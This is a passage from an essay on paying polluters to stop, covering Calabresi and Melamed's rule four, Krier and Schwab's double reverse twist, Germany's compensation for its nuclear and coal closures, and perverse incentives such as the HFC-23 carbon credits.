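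Some victims may also not be born yet. Calabresi and Melamed raise the possibility that present levels of pollution are tolerable now but will leave future generations with dangerous conditions that they cannot reverse. Those generations can neither choose under rule four nor contribute to the price, so what living people are willing to pay may understate the harm. Calabresi and Melamed treat this as a reason to limit pollution whatever the people now affected would accept. When a harm to third parties cannot be measured acceptably, they say, the state has to either ignore it or, if it thinks the harm great enough, forbid the transaction that causes it.

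### A thousand households

Now suppose everybody knows the harm. A plant's smoke costs each of 1,000 households $120, or $120,000 in all. Stopping would cost the plant $100,000, the court knows the exact figure, and rule four lets the households close the plant by paying it. If each pays $100, each is $20 better off.

A household deciding whether to contribute $100 can reason as follows. If the others raise the money without me, the smoke will stop and I will save $100. If they fall well short, my $100 will not close the plant. My contribution makes a difference only if it completes the fund. So whatever I expect the others to do, I will probably do better by saying that the smoke does not bother me.

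If 100 households drop out, the other 900 can still close the plant for about $111 each and come out ahead. At least 834 must pay, because with fewer, each share would be more than the $120 that closure is worth to a household. So up to 166 households can ride free, and every household would like to be one of them. If 167 try, the plant stays open and the town is $20,000 worse off than if it had paid for the closure.

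Krier and Schwab call this the paradox of rule four. Courts use a liability rule to spare a crowd from bargaining, but under rule four the crowd must still agree on whether to pay, which brings back the free riding the court was trying to avoid. Because the court fixes the price, the plant's owner can no longer demand $119,000, but the households are no better able to raise the money than they would be under rule three.

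Damages avoid this problem because the victims receive money. Each household can prove its own loss, alone or in a group suit, and be paid whether or not the others cooperate, while the plant's owner makes a single decision. The two rules also distort reports of harm differently, since a household claiming damages has reason to exaggerate and one asked to contribute has reason to understate. Levmore sees some use in this, because a rule that makes people pay even when they are in the right can encourage honest claims. That is true for a lone neighbour, but among a thousand households it leads people who really do mind the smoke to stay silent.

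Krier and Schwab think that groups cooperate fairly often despite the incentive to free ride. They cite laboratory experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which bargainers, including large groups, tended to reach the outcome with the largest total gain. A bigger surplus makes organising more worthwhile, although it also gives each participant more to hold out for. The laboratory results may not hold in a town, however, and the Sun City homeowners had collected very little even for their own lawsuits.

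### Getting a crowd to pay

Polinsky suggested that the many-victims problem might matter little because the victims can act as one party, most commonly through a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. Krier and Schwab reply that the lawyer then makes the choice, usually with little supervision from the clients or the judge. The lawyer cannot know how much each client minds the smoke and may put his own fee first. If the lawyer is no better than the judge at assessing the households' interests, the judge might as well order the households to pay. But then nobody has tested whether closing the plant is worth the price to them, and that test was the reason for using a liability rule.

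Class actions under rule four also face a more practical difficulty. Lawyers typically bring them for a share of the winnings, but here the class wins only the right to pay $100,000 to stop the activity, so there is no money to share.

A single affected party may step in, as Del Webb did, but it will look after its own stake. Krier and Schwab think that if the Arizona court had left Webb to bargain with Spur, Webb would probably have offered too little, because it cared mainly about the lots it could not sell and much less about the retirees who had already bought. The same thing happens in the town of 1,000 households if a developer still owns 300 of the houses. He loses only $36,000, so he will not pay $100,000 to close a plant that does $120,000 of harm in total.

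A special levy prevents free riding by making every household pay. If each pays $100, everyone gains $20, but only if the smoke harms everyone equally. If 400 households near the plant suffer $240 each and the 600 further away suffer $40 each, the total harm is still $120,000 and closure is still worthwhile, but an equal levy leaves the 600 worse off by $60 each. If the town votes, they will defeat it. A vote can also approve a closure that isn't worthwhile. If 600 households suffer $110 each and the other 400 suffer nothing, a majority will vote for a $100,000 closure that prevents only $66,000 of harm.

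A levy in proportion to each household's harm would avoid both mistakes, but someone would have to measure the harm house by house, and rule four was attractive because it spared the court that task. Public bodies usually use a cruder charge. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a town builds a new sidewalk outside fifty houses and charges every owner the same, because finding out who wants it more is too difficult.

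Courts are particularly reluctant to charge people for benefits they did not ask for. Calabresi and Melamed note that a judge will normally want an indisputable benefit, usually financial, and some acknowledgement from the recipient, such as a later promise to pay. They suggest that judges doubt their ability to tell real benefits from illusory ones. A resident who says the smoke never bothered her may be free riding or telling the truth, so a court that bills such residents will sometimes charge $100 to someone who gained nothing.

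The remaining option is a political body, such as a city or a sewer authority, which can decide to buy out the plant and tax the people who benefit. That removes the free riding and the need to organise, but it also removes the part of rule four that relied on the victims' own knowledge. Officials have to estimate H as well as C, and the victims make no choice that could correct those estimates.

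Krier and Schwab warn that legislatures and agencies can be expected to fail for much the same reasons as courts and crowds, including self-interest and the difficulty of collective action. In the town of 1,000 households, the plant's owner will lobby hard over a few thousand dollars of compensation that would cost each household a few dollars. If he talks the city up to $119,000, each household pays $119 and gains $1.

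For catastrophic hazards, the state is better placed to act for the victims. The neighbours of the pathogen laboratory cannot judge the risk, so little is lost by taking the choice away from them, and a government can hire people to inspect the laboratory and study the danger. General taxation also matches the payers to the beneficiaries more closely when an escape would harm the whole country. If the harm would cross borders, though, each government, like each household within a country, would prefer that the others pay.

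### The double reverse twist

Krier and Schwab offer another solution, based on what they call the best-chooser axiom. Other things being equal, the party that is better at choosing should decide whether to force a sale on the other. That is usually the side with fewer members, which in a pollution case is the polluter. Ayres and Goldbart likewise think a judge's main task is to identify the party that can choose more efficiently, whoever initially held the entitlement.

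Under a damages rule, the polluter chooses whether to stop, but it also pays. Krier and Schwab want a remedy for cases in which the polluter is innocent and should not have to pay. Their solution leaves the choice with the polluter but puts any payment on the residents. The judge estimates the residents' harm, as she would in awarding damages. If the polluter then closes or moves, the residents must pay it a sum equal to that harm. If it stays, it gets nothing. The polluter therefore holds a put option. The order is called a "double reverse twist" because rule four already reverses damages by making the plaintiffs pay, and this order adds a second reversal by giving the defendant the choice.

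In their example the harm is $100,000, and the polluter's business is worth either $50,000 or $500,000 to its owner. The owner will take the $100,000 and close if the business is worth $50,000, but will forgo the payment and stay open if it is worth $500,000. Both decisions are efficient, and neither requires the residents to agree on anything.

Here is how the town of 1,000 households fares under each arrangement, if the court or the city has every figure right and the harm is the same for all:

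| Arrangement | Who chooses | What the court or city must price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | The plant's owner | The harm | The plant stops; its owner loses $100,000 |
| Rule four, voluntary contributions | The households | The stopping cost | The plant probably goes on; each household suffers $120 |
| City buyout with an equal levy | Officials | Both | The plant stops; each household pays $100 and gains $20 |
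| Double reverse twist | The plant's owner | The harm | The plant stops; its owner gains $20,000; each household pays $120 and gains nothing |

The twist gives the whole surplus to the polluter. Krier and Schwab accept this because the remedy is for polluters who deserve compensation, and they point out that ordinary damages can also leave the surplus with a polluter who deserves it less. If the residents are innocent too, Krier and Schwab would make somebody like Webb pay. Otherwise the judge has to divide the bill among the residents, perhaps according to the value of their lots. The residents no longer have to choose together, but they still have to pay, and those who say the smoke never bothered them have the same complaint as they would under a levy.

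A more serious problem is that the party better at choosing may also be the one whose loss is easier to value. A single company is better at choosing than a thousand households, and its loss is probably easier to value than theirs. But if the company chooses, the court must value the households' harm, and the court can value the company's loss instead only if the households choose. Krier and Schwab concede that no liability rule can escape this conflict. A judge can use the axiom to decide who should choose, but she must separately judge which loss she can measure, and the two judgments may favor different rules.

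The twist also fails if the residents can protect themselves cheaply. If air conditioners would prevent most of the harm and the judge sets the payment at their cost, Krier and Schwab expect the residents to install them, even where it would have been cheaper for the plant to stop polluting.

It is also unclear who would bring such a case. Residents will not sue for an order that makes them pay. The polluter might, but it risks being found liable or getting less than it would cost to stop. These obstacles matter less outside the courts. When a government offers to pay farmers who take land out of cotton, the farmers choose whether to accept and the taxpayers pay, and people generally accept this. To copy the twist, the government would only have to set the payment equal to the harm that stopping prevents.

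For the pathogen laboratory, that payment would be $40 million or $2 million, depending on whose estimate of the risk the government accepted, so the dispute over the risk again decides whether the laboratory closes. The laboratory's staff may well know the risk better than anyone, but the owner will close only if the payment exceeds his $10 million stopping cost. If he privately believes that the chance of an escape is 1 in 500 and the government offers $2 million, he will stay open. Having to pay for the harm after an escape would give him a reason to act on what he knows, but only up to the value of what he owns, and very few laboratory owners have $20 billion.

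## How much the actor is owed, and whether payment can wait

In the examples so far, stopping cost the plant a fixed sum, and the court either knew the sum or misjudged it. A real court must first decide which losses to count. The Arizona Supreme Court did not specify which losses counted when it awarded Spur "a reasonable amount" of its costs.

Suppose a firm earns 30 a year, after its own expenses, from a plant that cost 200 to build. A court could measure its loss in four ways.

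The cost of moving or closing is what the firm spends because it has to stop, for example on dismantling, transport and severance pay. If the firm can move to an empty district for 150 and earn the same profit there, its loss is 150.

Unrecovered investment is what the owners put in and have not yet got back. Accountants estimate it by writing off part of the purchase price every year. If the purchase price was 200 and they have written off half, the unrecovered investment is 100.

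Lost profits are the future earnings the firm loses by stopping, minus any expenses it avoids. A valuer discounts them because money due later is worth less than money today. At a discount rate of 10%, a profit of 30 a year forever is worth 300 today (30 ÷ 0.10).

Market value is what a buyer would pay for the business as it stands. Buyers pay for future profits, so this should also be about 300, or less if they fear a ban or expect the plant to wear out.

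A firm that can move for 150 has no good claim to 300 in lost profits, because moving preserves those profits. If it cannot move, it loses the 300, less what it can get for the land and machinery. A court should also take care when adding these measures together, because owners recover their investment through profits. A firm that receives 300 for lost profits and another 100 for unrecovered investment has collected the same 100 twice.

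### One firm, five figures

The case of the German energy company RWE shows how much these measures can differ. RWE burns lignite, a soft brown coal with too little energy to be worth transporting far, so its power stations are beside its mines and cannot move. In 2020 Germany passed a law to end coal power by 2038. The figures below come from the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024), which reviewed Germany's payment to RWE under EU subsidy rules.

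| What the figure measures | Sum | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Lost profits plus the extra costs of closing early | €8.7 billion | RWE's own estimate in 2019: €5.5 billion of profits and €3.2 billion of costs |
| The agreed payment | €2.6 billion, or about €1.7 billion in present value | Negotiation between RWE and the government |
| Lost profits of eight installations up to the end of 2026 | About €2.2 billion in present value | A consultant's calculation for the government in 2022 |
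| Unrecovered investment in the two newest units | About €570 million | RWE's accounts, projected to 2030 |
| All the compensation RWE should receive | At most €154 million | Greenpeace |

RWE's figure is more than fifty times Greenpeace's. Much of the gap comes from the choice of measure. The eight installations in the consultant's calculation opened between 1962 and 1976, and RWE would have fully written them off by the time they closed. Their unrecovered investment is therefore zero, but their lost profits come to €2.2 billion.

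The number of years matters as much. Three years of the annual profit of 30 are worth about 75, compared with 300 if the profit lasts forever. Greenpeace argued for a limit of three years, following a study by the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute. The government's first calculation for the lignite operators assumed that some installations could run for another 48 to 70 years.

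### Profits that depend on an uninsured risk

All four measures leave out the danger to other people. Suppose the firm earning 30 a year also imposes an expected harm of 20 a year that it neither pays for nor insures, for example through a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does 20,000 of damage. The firm is worth 300, so its owners could lose no more than about 300 in such an accident, and a buyer has little reason to worry about the other 19,700.

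If the firm had to insure against the whole risk, the premium would be at least 20 a year. That would leave a profit of 10, making the business worth 100 at the same discount rate. The other 200 of its market value exists only because other people carry the risk. A public body that pays 300 to close the firm is paying the owners 200 for a benefit they took from the public.

But the net value of 100 may be too low, since a firm that had to pay for its own accidents would look for ways to prevent them. If safety work costing 5 a year cut the expected harm from 20 a year to 5, the firm would keep 20 a year and be worth 200. A valuer who deducts uninsured risk should therefore deduct the cost of the cheapest combination of precautions and remaining harm.

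Courts should not use the net value as the price under rule four. The harm of 20 a year is worth 200 in total and the profits are worth 300, so the plant should stay open if we ignore customers and workers. If potential victims must pay 300 to close it, they will decline. If they must pay only the net value of 100, they will accept, and a plant worth 300 will close to prevent 200 of harm. Using the net value counts the harm twice, once when the court deducts it from the price and again when the victims weigh it against the price.

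Deducting the risk also leaves nothing to pay in the cases where closure is most clearly worthwhile. If a plant earns 30 a year and its expected harm is 40, closing it saves society 10 a year, but the firm's net value is negative, so the owner gets nothing. The owner would be paid only if profits exceeded the estimated harm and the state closed the plant anyway, perhaps because it distrusted the estimate or thought that nobody should have to bear such a risk.

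Owners can reply that they relied on existing law, which allowed the plant to run without insurance. Someone who bought the business last year may have paid 300 for it, in which case the seller took the gain from the uninsured risk. If the state now pays 100, the new owner loses 200 without having broken any rule.

This reply is good for a recent buyer but much weaker for someone who built the plant thirty years ago and has saved 20 a year in premiums ever since. The reply also bears on which measure of compensation to use. An owner relies on the law when he spends money, so he can fairly ask for what he spent and has not recovered. It is harder to see how he relied on it for decades of future profit.

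### Germany's nuclear closures

German judges made a similar distinction when they ruled on the end of nuclear power. In 2002 parliament decided to phase it out and gave each power station a fixed quantity of electricity that it could still generate, but no closing date. Parliament based the quantities on a working life of 32 years, so that owners could recover their investment and earn an adequate profit, and let owners transfer unused quantities between stations. In late 2010 a new government persuaded parliament to increase the quantities enough to run the stations for about 12 more years on average.

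Then in March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. By August the German parliament had cancelled the 2010 addition and set fixed closing dates, without providing compensation. The power companies put their total losses at about €19 billion, according to *German utilities win nuclear dispute*, from the German broadcaster DW.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) mostly upheld the closure of Germany's nuclear power stations. The judges held that the state expropriates property only when it also acquires it, which Germany had not done. Parliament had restricted how the owners could use their power stations, and such a restriction normally requires payment only if it would be disproportionate without it. The judges also gave property in nuclear power weaker protection than most property, because it does little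 for anyone's personal freedom and involves a technology with extreme risks and no settled way to dispose of the waste.

They then treated each of the companies' losses differently depending on its origin. Parliament could cancel the 2010 addition without paying anything, because the companies had done nothing to earn the extra electricity, had received it through a political decision, and had held the right to it for only a few months. The addition was 1,804 terawatt-hours. At the rate the government later paid for other lost electricity, it would have come to about €60 billion, although most of that would have been earned many years later and was worth much less in 2011.

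The quantities from 2002 had stronger protection, since parliament had granted them to make up for ending the companies' right to run the stations indefinitely. Vattenfall, a Swedish state company, could no longer generate about 46,000 gigawatt-hours of its quantity in its own stations, and RWE could no longer generate between 36,000 and 42,000. Their competitors E.ON and EnBW had capacity to spare, but as the only likely buyers they could have more or less dictated the price. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore required parliament to provide a remedy, which could be longer operating lives, a guaranteed sale on reasonable terms, or money. Any payment had to be appropriate but did not have to equal the full value of the lost electricity.

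The companies could also claim money they had invested in their stations because of the 2010 extension, if the cancellation had made the investment worthless. The claim covered only investments made between 28 October 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the government announced a temporary halt. Companies that invested earlier did so at their own risk, and after the halt nobody could reasonably rely on the extension. The judges also ruled out paying a company both for lost electricity and for the investments meant to produce it.

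The judges took the danger of a nuclear accident into account by weakening the owners' protection, so that parliament could cancel the most profitable part without payment and pay less than full value for the rest. They never estimated the expected cost of an accident or deducted it from the companies' profits. This approach gives a legislature more freedom than the calculation of 300 and 100 would, but it provides no figure.

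The government and the companies did not reach a settlement until March 2021, almost ten years after the first stations closed. Under a 2018 law, the companies would have learned the exact amount only in 2023, as World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* explains. In September 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court (2020) found that parliament had still not remedied the breach, more than two years after its deadline. Under the settlement, Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million, or about €2.4 billion in all. The rate for lost electricity was €33.22 per megawatt-hour, and in return the companies dropped all their lawsuits.

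Vattenfall had claimed nearly €4.7 billion in an international arbitration, according to the trade news site Greentech Media, and it settled for less than a third of that. Its chief executive, Anna Borg, called the result a conservative implementation of the court decisions that was acceptable in the end. The whole settlement was about 13% of the €19 billion that the companies had estimated as their losses. Claimants have reason to exaggerate, so neither comparison proves that the companies received too little, but both sides knew from the judgment that most of the losses did not have to be compensated.

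### Negotiating with lignite companies

For lignite, the government agreed on compensation with the operators before any court had ruled. The 2020 law set €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG, the main operator in eastern Germany. Together the two companies owned about 90% of lignite capacity. In 2021 they signed a contract that spread the payments over 15 years and barred them from suing.

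The government could perhaps have paid much less. RWE said that closure without payment would have been unconstitutional and that it would have gone to court. But local energy companies that complained to the European Commission cited a 2018 paper in which the German parliament's research service concluded from the nuclear judgment that the state could in principle close old, written-off power stations without compensation. Of RWE's 16 installations, 13 were then about fifty years old. The agreed sum therefore paid for avoiding a lawsuit as well as for lost profits. The campaign network CAN complained that nobody could tell how the sum was divided between lost profits, restoring the mines and giving up the right to sue.

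In March 2021 the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether the sums were too high. It doubted that the stations would have run for so many more years. It also doubted the government's prices, which came from 2018 projections and did not include the later rise in the cost of carbon dioxide permits. The government had given separate figures for only two installations and had not shown how much the result depended on its assumptions.

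The government replied with the calculation of €2.2 billion. It counted only nine installations, one of which had no lost profits, and nothing after 2026. This removed the speculation about the distant future, but for the four installations due to close from the end of 2022, the consultant used market prices from two weeks in the autumn of that year, when Russia's war on Ukraine had disrupted gas supplies. Electricity averaged €235 per megawatt-hour in 2022, nearly eight times the average for 2020. The government had once justified the €2.6 billion with decades of modest profits, and now justified it with a few years of very high ones. The local energy companies objected that the war was being used to justify a payment the government had promised in completely different conditions.

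Their objection is fair, since the parties had fixed the sum before anyone produced this calculation, but it does not show that RWE was overpaid. RWE did give up the chance to sell electricity at those prices, and the calculation left out the seven installations closing after 2026. But in October 2022 RWE also agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038 for no extra money. The government said that running two older units for another 15 months would offset the loss. If so, eight years of profit from the most efficient lignite units in the Rhineland were worth only about as much as 15 months of profit from two old ones at crisis prices, which casts doubt on the €5.5 billion of lost profits that RWE had claimed in 2019.

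Greenpeace identified three assumptions that had inflated the first calculation. The electricity and carbon prices were arbitrary, the period was too long, and the government had overlooked savings from closing. Closing a station saves nearly all its fixed costs and about a fifth of the mine's. Counting these savings would by itself have cut the compensation by more than half. After correcting all three assumptions, Greenpeace put the ceiling at €154 million for RWE and €189 million for LEAG.

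The Health and Environment Alliance, a campaign group, objected that the government should have deducted the cost of illness caused by air pollution from the lost profits. This is the 300 and 100 example applied to lignite, except that only part of the harm was still uninsured. Power stations have to buy a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the calculations counted permits as a cost, so some of the climate damage had already been deducted from the profits. Another group, the European Environmental Bureau, estimated that RWE's permits would cost €19.5 billion by 2039 and thought this would make any profit impossible. If it was right, RWE's stopping cost was close to zero and the government paid for closures that would have happened anyway.

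The European Commission rejected the complaint that the payment broke the polluter-pays principle. It reasoned that the payment covered only losses caused by the early closure, not costs RWE would have had to bear anyway. This answers the fear that taxpayers would pay to restore the mines. The health argument is about the size of the profits, so it still applies even if the closure caused the loss of all of them.

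The Commission approved the payment in December 2023, as DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* (2023) reported.

### Auctions for hard coal

Germany set payments for closing hard-coal power stations differently, through annual auctions that began in 2020 and were due to end in 2026. Owners bid for a payment to close. From 2027 the state can close the remaining stations without paying. Auctions suited hard-coal stations because they buy their fuel on the world market, so closing one does not disrupt a neighbouring mine's plans.

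Suppose the government wants to close one of three similar stations, and closing would cost their owners 40, 70 and 100. The owner who would lose 40 can ask for more, but he has to stay below what he expects the next owner to bid, so the government pays between 40 and 70. It finds the cheapest closure without examining anyone's accounts, and an owner who exaggerates his loss risks being left out.

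Owners also bid less if they expect the state to close their stations later without payment. If a station could run profitably until 2035 but the state will close it in 2028, its owner gives up only the profits up to 2028 by closing now. Rule three applies to the owner while the auctions last, and something like rule one applies afterwards. How far the bids fall depends on whether owners believe the state will refuse to pay later.

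An auction still measures only what the owner loses. If a station makes money by sending smoke over its neighbours without paying for it, that profit raises the owner's bid. An auction decided on price alone would also favour stations that are cheap to close because they hardly run, even though closing them achieves little. A buyer can correct for both problems by ranking bids by the harm each closure prevents, but then somebody has to estimate that harm.

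ClientEarth, a legal campaign group, thought well-designed auctions would have been better than lump sums for lignite too. The local energy companies wanted RWE's large lignite units to bid against the small ones. The European Commission disagreed, because RWE owned all the mines and larger stations in the Rhineland and the small stations depended on its coal. With two main bidders who could each guess the other's position, an auction would probably have ended much like the negotiation that took place.

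### Paying later for what nobody yet knows

RWE closed six installations between December 2020 and the end of 2022 without receiving any money, because the European Commission had not yet approved the payment. RWE was evidently willing to rely on a law and a signed contract. But it will receive its €2.6 billion in ten instalments ending in 2029, and partly because of that delay, the government valued the payment at only €1.7 billion.

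LEAG's payment uses delay more deliberately. In November 2025 the EU approved up to €1.75 billion to cover fixed extra costs, including support for workers, and lost profits that officials will calculate later by an agreed formula, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. Clean Energy Wire reports that LEAG's stations close between 2028 and 2038, so with a formula officials don't have to guess the price of electricity ten years ahead. LEAG had opposed later adjustments, arguing that companies and regions needed certainty and that a contract exists partly to settle who bears the risk of changing prices.

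Payment can wait here because the cost of stopping depends on market prices that will eventually become known. Delaying payment until somebody knows whether the activity was dangerous is much harder, though courts do something similar when they stop an activity before a trial.

An American federal judge can issue a preliminary injunction, which stops the defendant until the case is decided. Under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the plaintiff must give security, often a bond, in an amount the judge considers proper. A defendant who turns out to have been wrongfully stopped can recover his costs and damages from that security. English courts usually require the claimant to give a cross-undertaking in damages, which is a promise to the court that she will pay the defendant's losses if the judge later decides that she should.

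Either device makes the plaintiff consider how likely she is to be wrong. Suppose halting a plant for a year costs its owner 120 and the plaintiff thinks she has an 80% chance of winning at trial. She then expects to pay 20% of 120, or 24, so asking for the halt makes sense if a year of pollution would cost her more than that. A plaintiff with a weak case expects to pay more. Under rule four she would pay the whole 120, even if she was right.

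These protections for defendants are limited. American defendants can generally recover no more than the amount of the bond, and judges often set a low bond when a public-interest group sues to protect the environment. In England, a promise to compensate the defendant is worth only as much as the person who makes it can pay. The United States government does not have to give security at all, and English courts often excuse public authorities that are enforcing the law. So the government, the party most likely to halt a catastrophic hazard, may owe nothing if it is mistaken.

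The main difficulty is deciding afterwards whether the halt was mistaken. For smoke, a trial can usually settle this, because the smoke was there before the halt and witnesses can describe it. There is no such evidence for a rare catastrophe. In the pathogen laboratory example, if the experts' rival estimates of 1 in 500 and 1 in 10,000 are yearly chances of an escape, the expected harm is $40 million or $2 million a year. A year's halt that costs $5 million is worthwhile on the first estimate and wasteful on the second. The halt can't show which estimate is right, because a halted laboratory has no escapes in either case.

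Letting the laboratory run would do little to show which estimate is right. Suppose an official thinks the two estimates equally likely, and ten years then pass without an escape. The chance of that is about 98% on the higher estimate and 99.9% on the lower one, so he should lower his probability for the higher estimate only from 50% to 49.5%.

If a halt is justified only when an escape would really have happened, then even on the higher estimate it will count as unjustified in 499 years out of 500. A promise to pay for mistakes then means, in practice, paying every time, as under rule four, and it no longer gives the person asking for the halt any reason to check whether the danger is real.

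Germany's halt in 2011 raised the same problem. After Fukushima, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the oldest reactors to shut for three months, and they never restarted. World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016) describes the orders as issued without independent advice on the safety of the plants. The Federal Constitutional Court noted in 2016 that almost everyone agreed Fukushima had revealed nothing new about German reactors. If payment had depended on whether the three months produced evidence of danger, the companies would have been paid. The judges reviewed the permanent closures by another standard. They held that for a technology with a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, parliament could respond to a change in the public's willingness to accept a known risk.

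Payment could instead depend on something more common than the disaster, such as equipment failures. Suppose that once a year something goes wrong in the laboratory that would release the pathogen unless an air filter or a backup seal stops it. If the filter fails 1 time in 20 and the seal 1 time in 25, the yearly chance of an escape is 1 in 500. If each fails 1 time in 100, it is 1 in 10,000. Inspectors who test the filter a hundred times during the halt can expect about five failures in the first case and one in the second, so they can usually tell which estimate is closer. The owner would receive his $5 million if the equipment passed a standard that both sides had agreed before the halt. But the tests cover only the failures somebody anticipated, and the two chances can be multiplied only if the filter and the seal fail independently. If a power cut disables both, the laboratory could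 pass every test and still be dangerous.

If nobody knows which component to test, the parties could name a panel of experts in advance to estimate the risk. The person who halted the laboratory would pay if the estimate was below an agreed level. The halt would then be judged by the evidence available, as it should be, but the two sides would fight over who sat on the panel.

The authority could also pay by the month. It could halt the laboratory without payment for a short period, then pay its lost profits every month until it either showed that the risk was above the agreed level or let the work resume. The authority would then have a reason to investigate quickly, and the owner would not go bankrupt waiting for a verdict. The formula for such payments need not be complicated. Germany already uses one for three lignite units that it will hold in reserve for up to four years before they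 close, based mainly on the profits they would have made in those years. But an authority short of money may lift the halt because it cannot afford another month, even though the experts have learned nothing more about the risk.

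## What the prospect of payment does to later behaviour

Every payment described so far went to a business that already existed. But expecting to be paid to close may also affect whether people build such businesses and where they put them. A buyout that looks cheap for one plant can become expensive once other investors hear about it and build plants in the hope of being bought out too.

### Charges, subsidies and new plants

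A government that wants less smoke can charge a plant for each tonne it emits or pay it for each tonne it refrains from emitting. Let P be the plant's yearly profit before either policy, e the tonnes it emits, and t the rate per tonne. To pay for reductions, the government also needs a baseline, b, which is the quantity it assumes the plant would otherwise have emitted. The plant's profit is then:

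- under a charge, P − t × e
- under a subsidy, P + t × (b − e)

The second expression equals the first plus t × b. Because t × b does not depend on what the plant now emits, both policies give an existing plant the same incentive to cut each tonne. The extra t × b matters to an investor who has not yet built a plant.

Suppose a plant earns 15 a year and emits 10 tonnes of smoke, and each tonne does harm of 2. The government sets the rate at 2 and the baseline at 10 tonnes. An investor is considering building an identical plant, on which his loan repayments would be 18 a year whether or not he ran it.

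| Yearly result | No policy | Charge | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing plant carries on | 15 | −5 | 15 |
| Existing plant closes | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| New plant, best result after repayments | −3 | −18 | 2 |

The existing plant closes under either the charge or the subsidy. Nobody would build the new plant without a policy, and the charge makes it even less attractive. Under the subsidy, the investor builds it, leaves it idle and collects 20 a year, if the government also gives newcomers a baseline.

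In *The Theory of Environmental Policy*, William Baumol and Wallace Oates show that a subsidy for cutting pollution can reduce emissions from each firm in a competitive industry and still increase the total, because it attracts new firms or keeps existing ones from leaving. If ten firms each cut their emissions from 10 tonnes to 8, but the subsidy draws in four more like them, the total rises from 100 tonnes to 112.

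Existing firms may also try to raise the baseline. Morton Kamien, Nancy Schwartz and Trenery Dolbear argued in 1966 that a firm expecting payment for reductions has a reason to pollute more beforehand, so that it can be paid for larger cuts. Plott and Mestelman (1968), in *A Note on the Symmetry between Bribes and Charges*, replied with a model in which firms lack complete information and the payment gives the best result while the tax does not. They concluded that neither policy is better in general, because the result depends on the details of the model. Their reply is a good reason not to assume that a tax always works better than a payment, but it doesn't solve the problem for a government whose baseline firms can still change.

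### A plant built to be bought out

The simplest case is a single buyout. A plant costs 30 to build, running it would bring in profits worth 10, and the neighbours or the state will pay 50 to close it. Nobody would build the plant to run it, because the owner would lose 20, but building it to collect the closure payment gains him 20. The public then pays 50 to remove a hazard that would not have existed without the offer, and society wastes the 30 spent on construction.

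Building the plant can be profitable even if a buyout is uncertain. If the owner could earn 10 by running the plant when no offer comes, building is profitable whenever the chance of an offer exceeds one half. If running it would earn 25, which nearly justifies building without a buyout, the chance only needs to exceed one in five.

Whether anybody would offer 50 depends on the rule. Under rule three, the owner can ask for anything up to the harm he threatens, so a plant that is nearly worthless to run but does harm of 60 could well sell for 50. Krier and Schwab's double reverse twist, which pays a polluter a sum equal to the harm if it closes, has the same weakness. Rule four is safer because the payment is the owner's loss from stopping. A court that awarded lost profits would give this builder 10, and he would lose 20. If it awarded his unrecovered investment, he would get back his 30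 and break even. He profits under rule four only if the court overestimates his loss.

Compensation that only refunds an investor's costs can still encourage bad investments, because it removes the risk of loss. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar, made this argument about legal changes generally in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He treated compensation as a form of insurance, and people with free insurance take too many risks. Suppose that a plant costs 30 and has a 60% chance of proving safe, in which case it earns 45. Otherwise the state closes it. Without compensation, the investor expects to earn 27 and does not build. If the state refunds the 30 when it closes the plant, he expects 39 and builds, although the plant loses 3 on average before compensation. Kaplow saw little reason to treat the risk of legal change differently from the risk of a fall in demand, for which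 nobody compensates investors.

His argument is strongest when the state closes plants only because they are dangerous. If it also closes harmless ones to win votes, investors who expect no compensation will avoid some worthwhile projects. A government that pays nothing may also be less careful about which plants it closes.

### Victims who move closer

If a hazardous business can be closed without compensation, developers have too little reason to build elsewhere. Suppose a developer can build houses beside a feedlot or on another site that costs 15 more, and closing the feedlot would cost its owner 100. If residents can have the feedlot closed without paying, the developer saves 15 by building next to it, and the feedlot's owner loses 100. If the developer has to pay for the closure, he takes the other site. Webb faced a choice of this kind when it built towards the pens on cheap farmland.

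The economist Donald Wittman's 1980 paper on coming to the nuisance, *First Come, First Served*, argues that a court should consider the parties' earlier choices about where to locate as well as who can end the conflict most cheaply now. If 5,000 people move next to a feedlot, closing it may become the cheaper solution, even though the houses should never have been built there. But if the law always protected whoever came first, a feedlot owner could put a few cattle on land he expected a town to need and then demand payment to leave.

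Compensating either side in full weakens its reason to stay out of the other's way. A court can reduce the problem by denying compensation for losses the claimant could cheaply have avoided when he chose the site, but it then has to work out what he knew at the time. The Arizona Supreme Court attempted this with its foreseeability test.

### Factories that earned credits for their waste

The best evidence that payments can create the harm they are meant to remove comes from the carbon credit market. Factories making the coolant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto climate treaty's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could burn the gas and sell credits to polluters in richer countries.

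Each tonne of HFC-23 destroyed earned 11,700 credits. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* puts the cost of destruction at less than €1 per credit, while credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008. At that peak, a tonne brought in about €280,000 and cost less than €12,000 to destroy. According to a Macmillan textbook, the legal researcher Michael Wara calculated that in some years the factories made more than twice as much from credits as from the coolant. The scheme paid a market price for the harm avoided, regardless of what it cost to stop.

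Carbon credits for burning HFC-23, a waste gas from making coolant, gave factories a reason to produce more of it. A well-run plant can produce as little as 1.4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of coolant, while a careless one can produce over 4. A factory making 1,000 tonnes of coolant would have 16 more tonnes to burn at a rate of 3% than at 1.4%, which would earn it another €1.9 million at €10 a credit.

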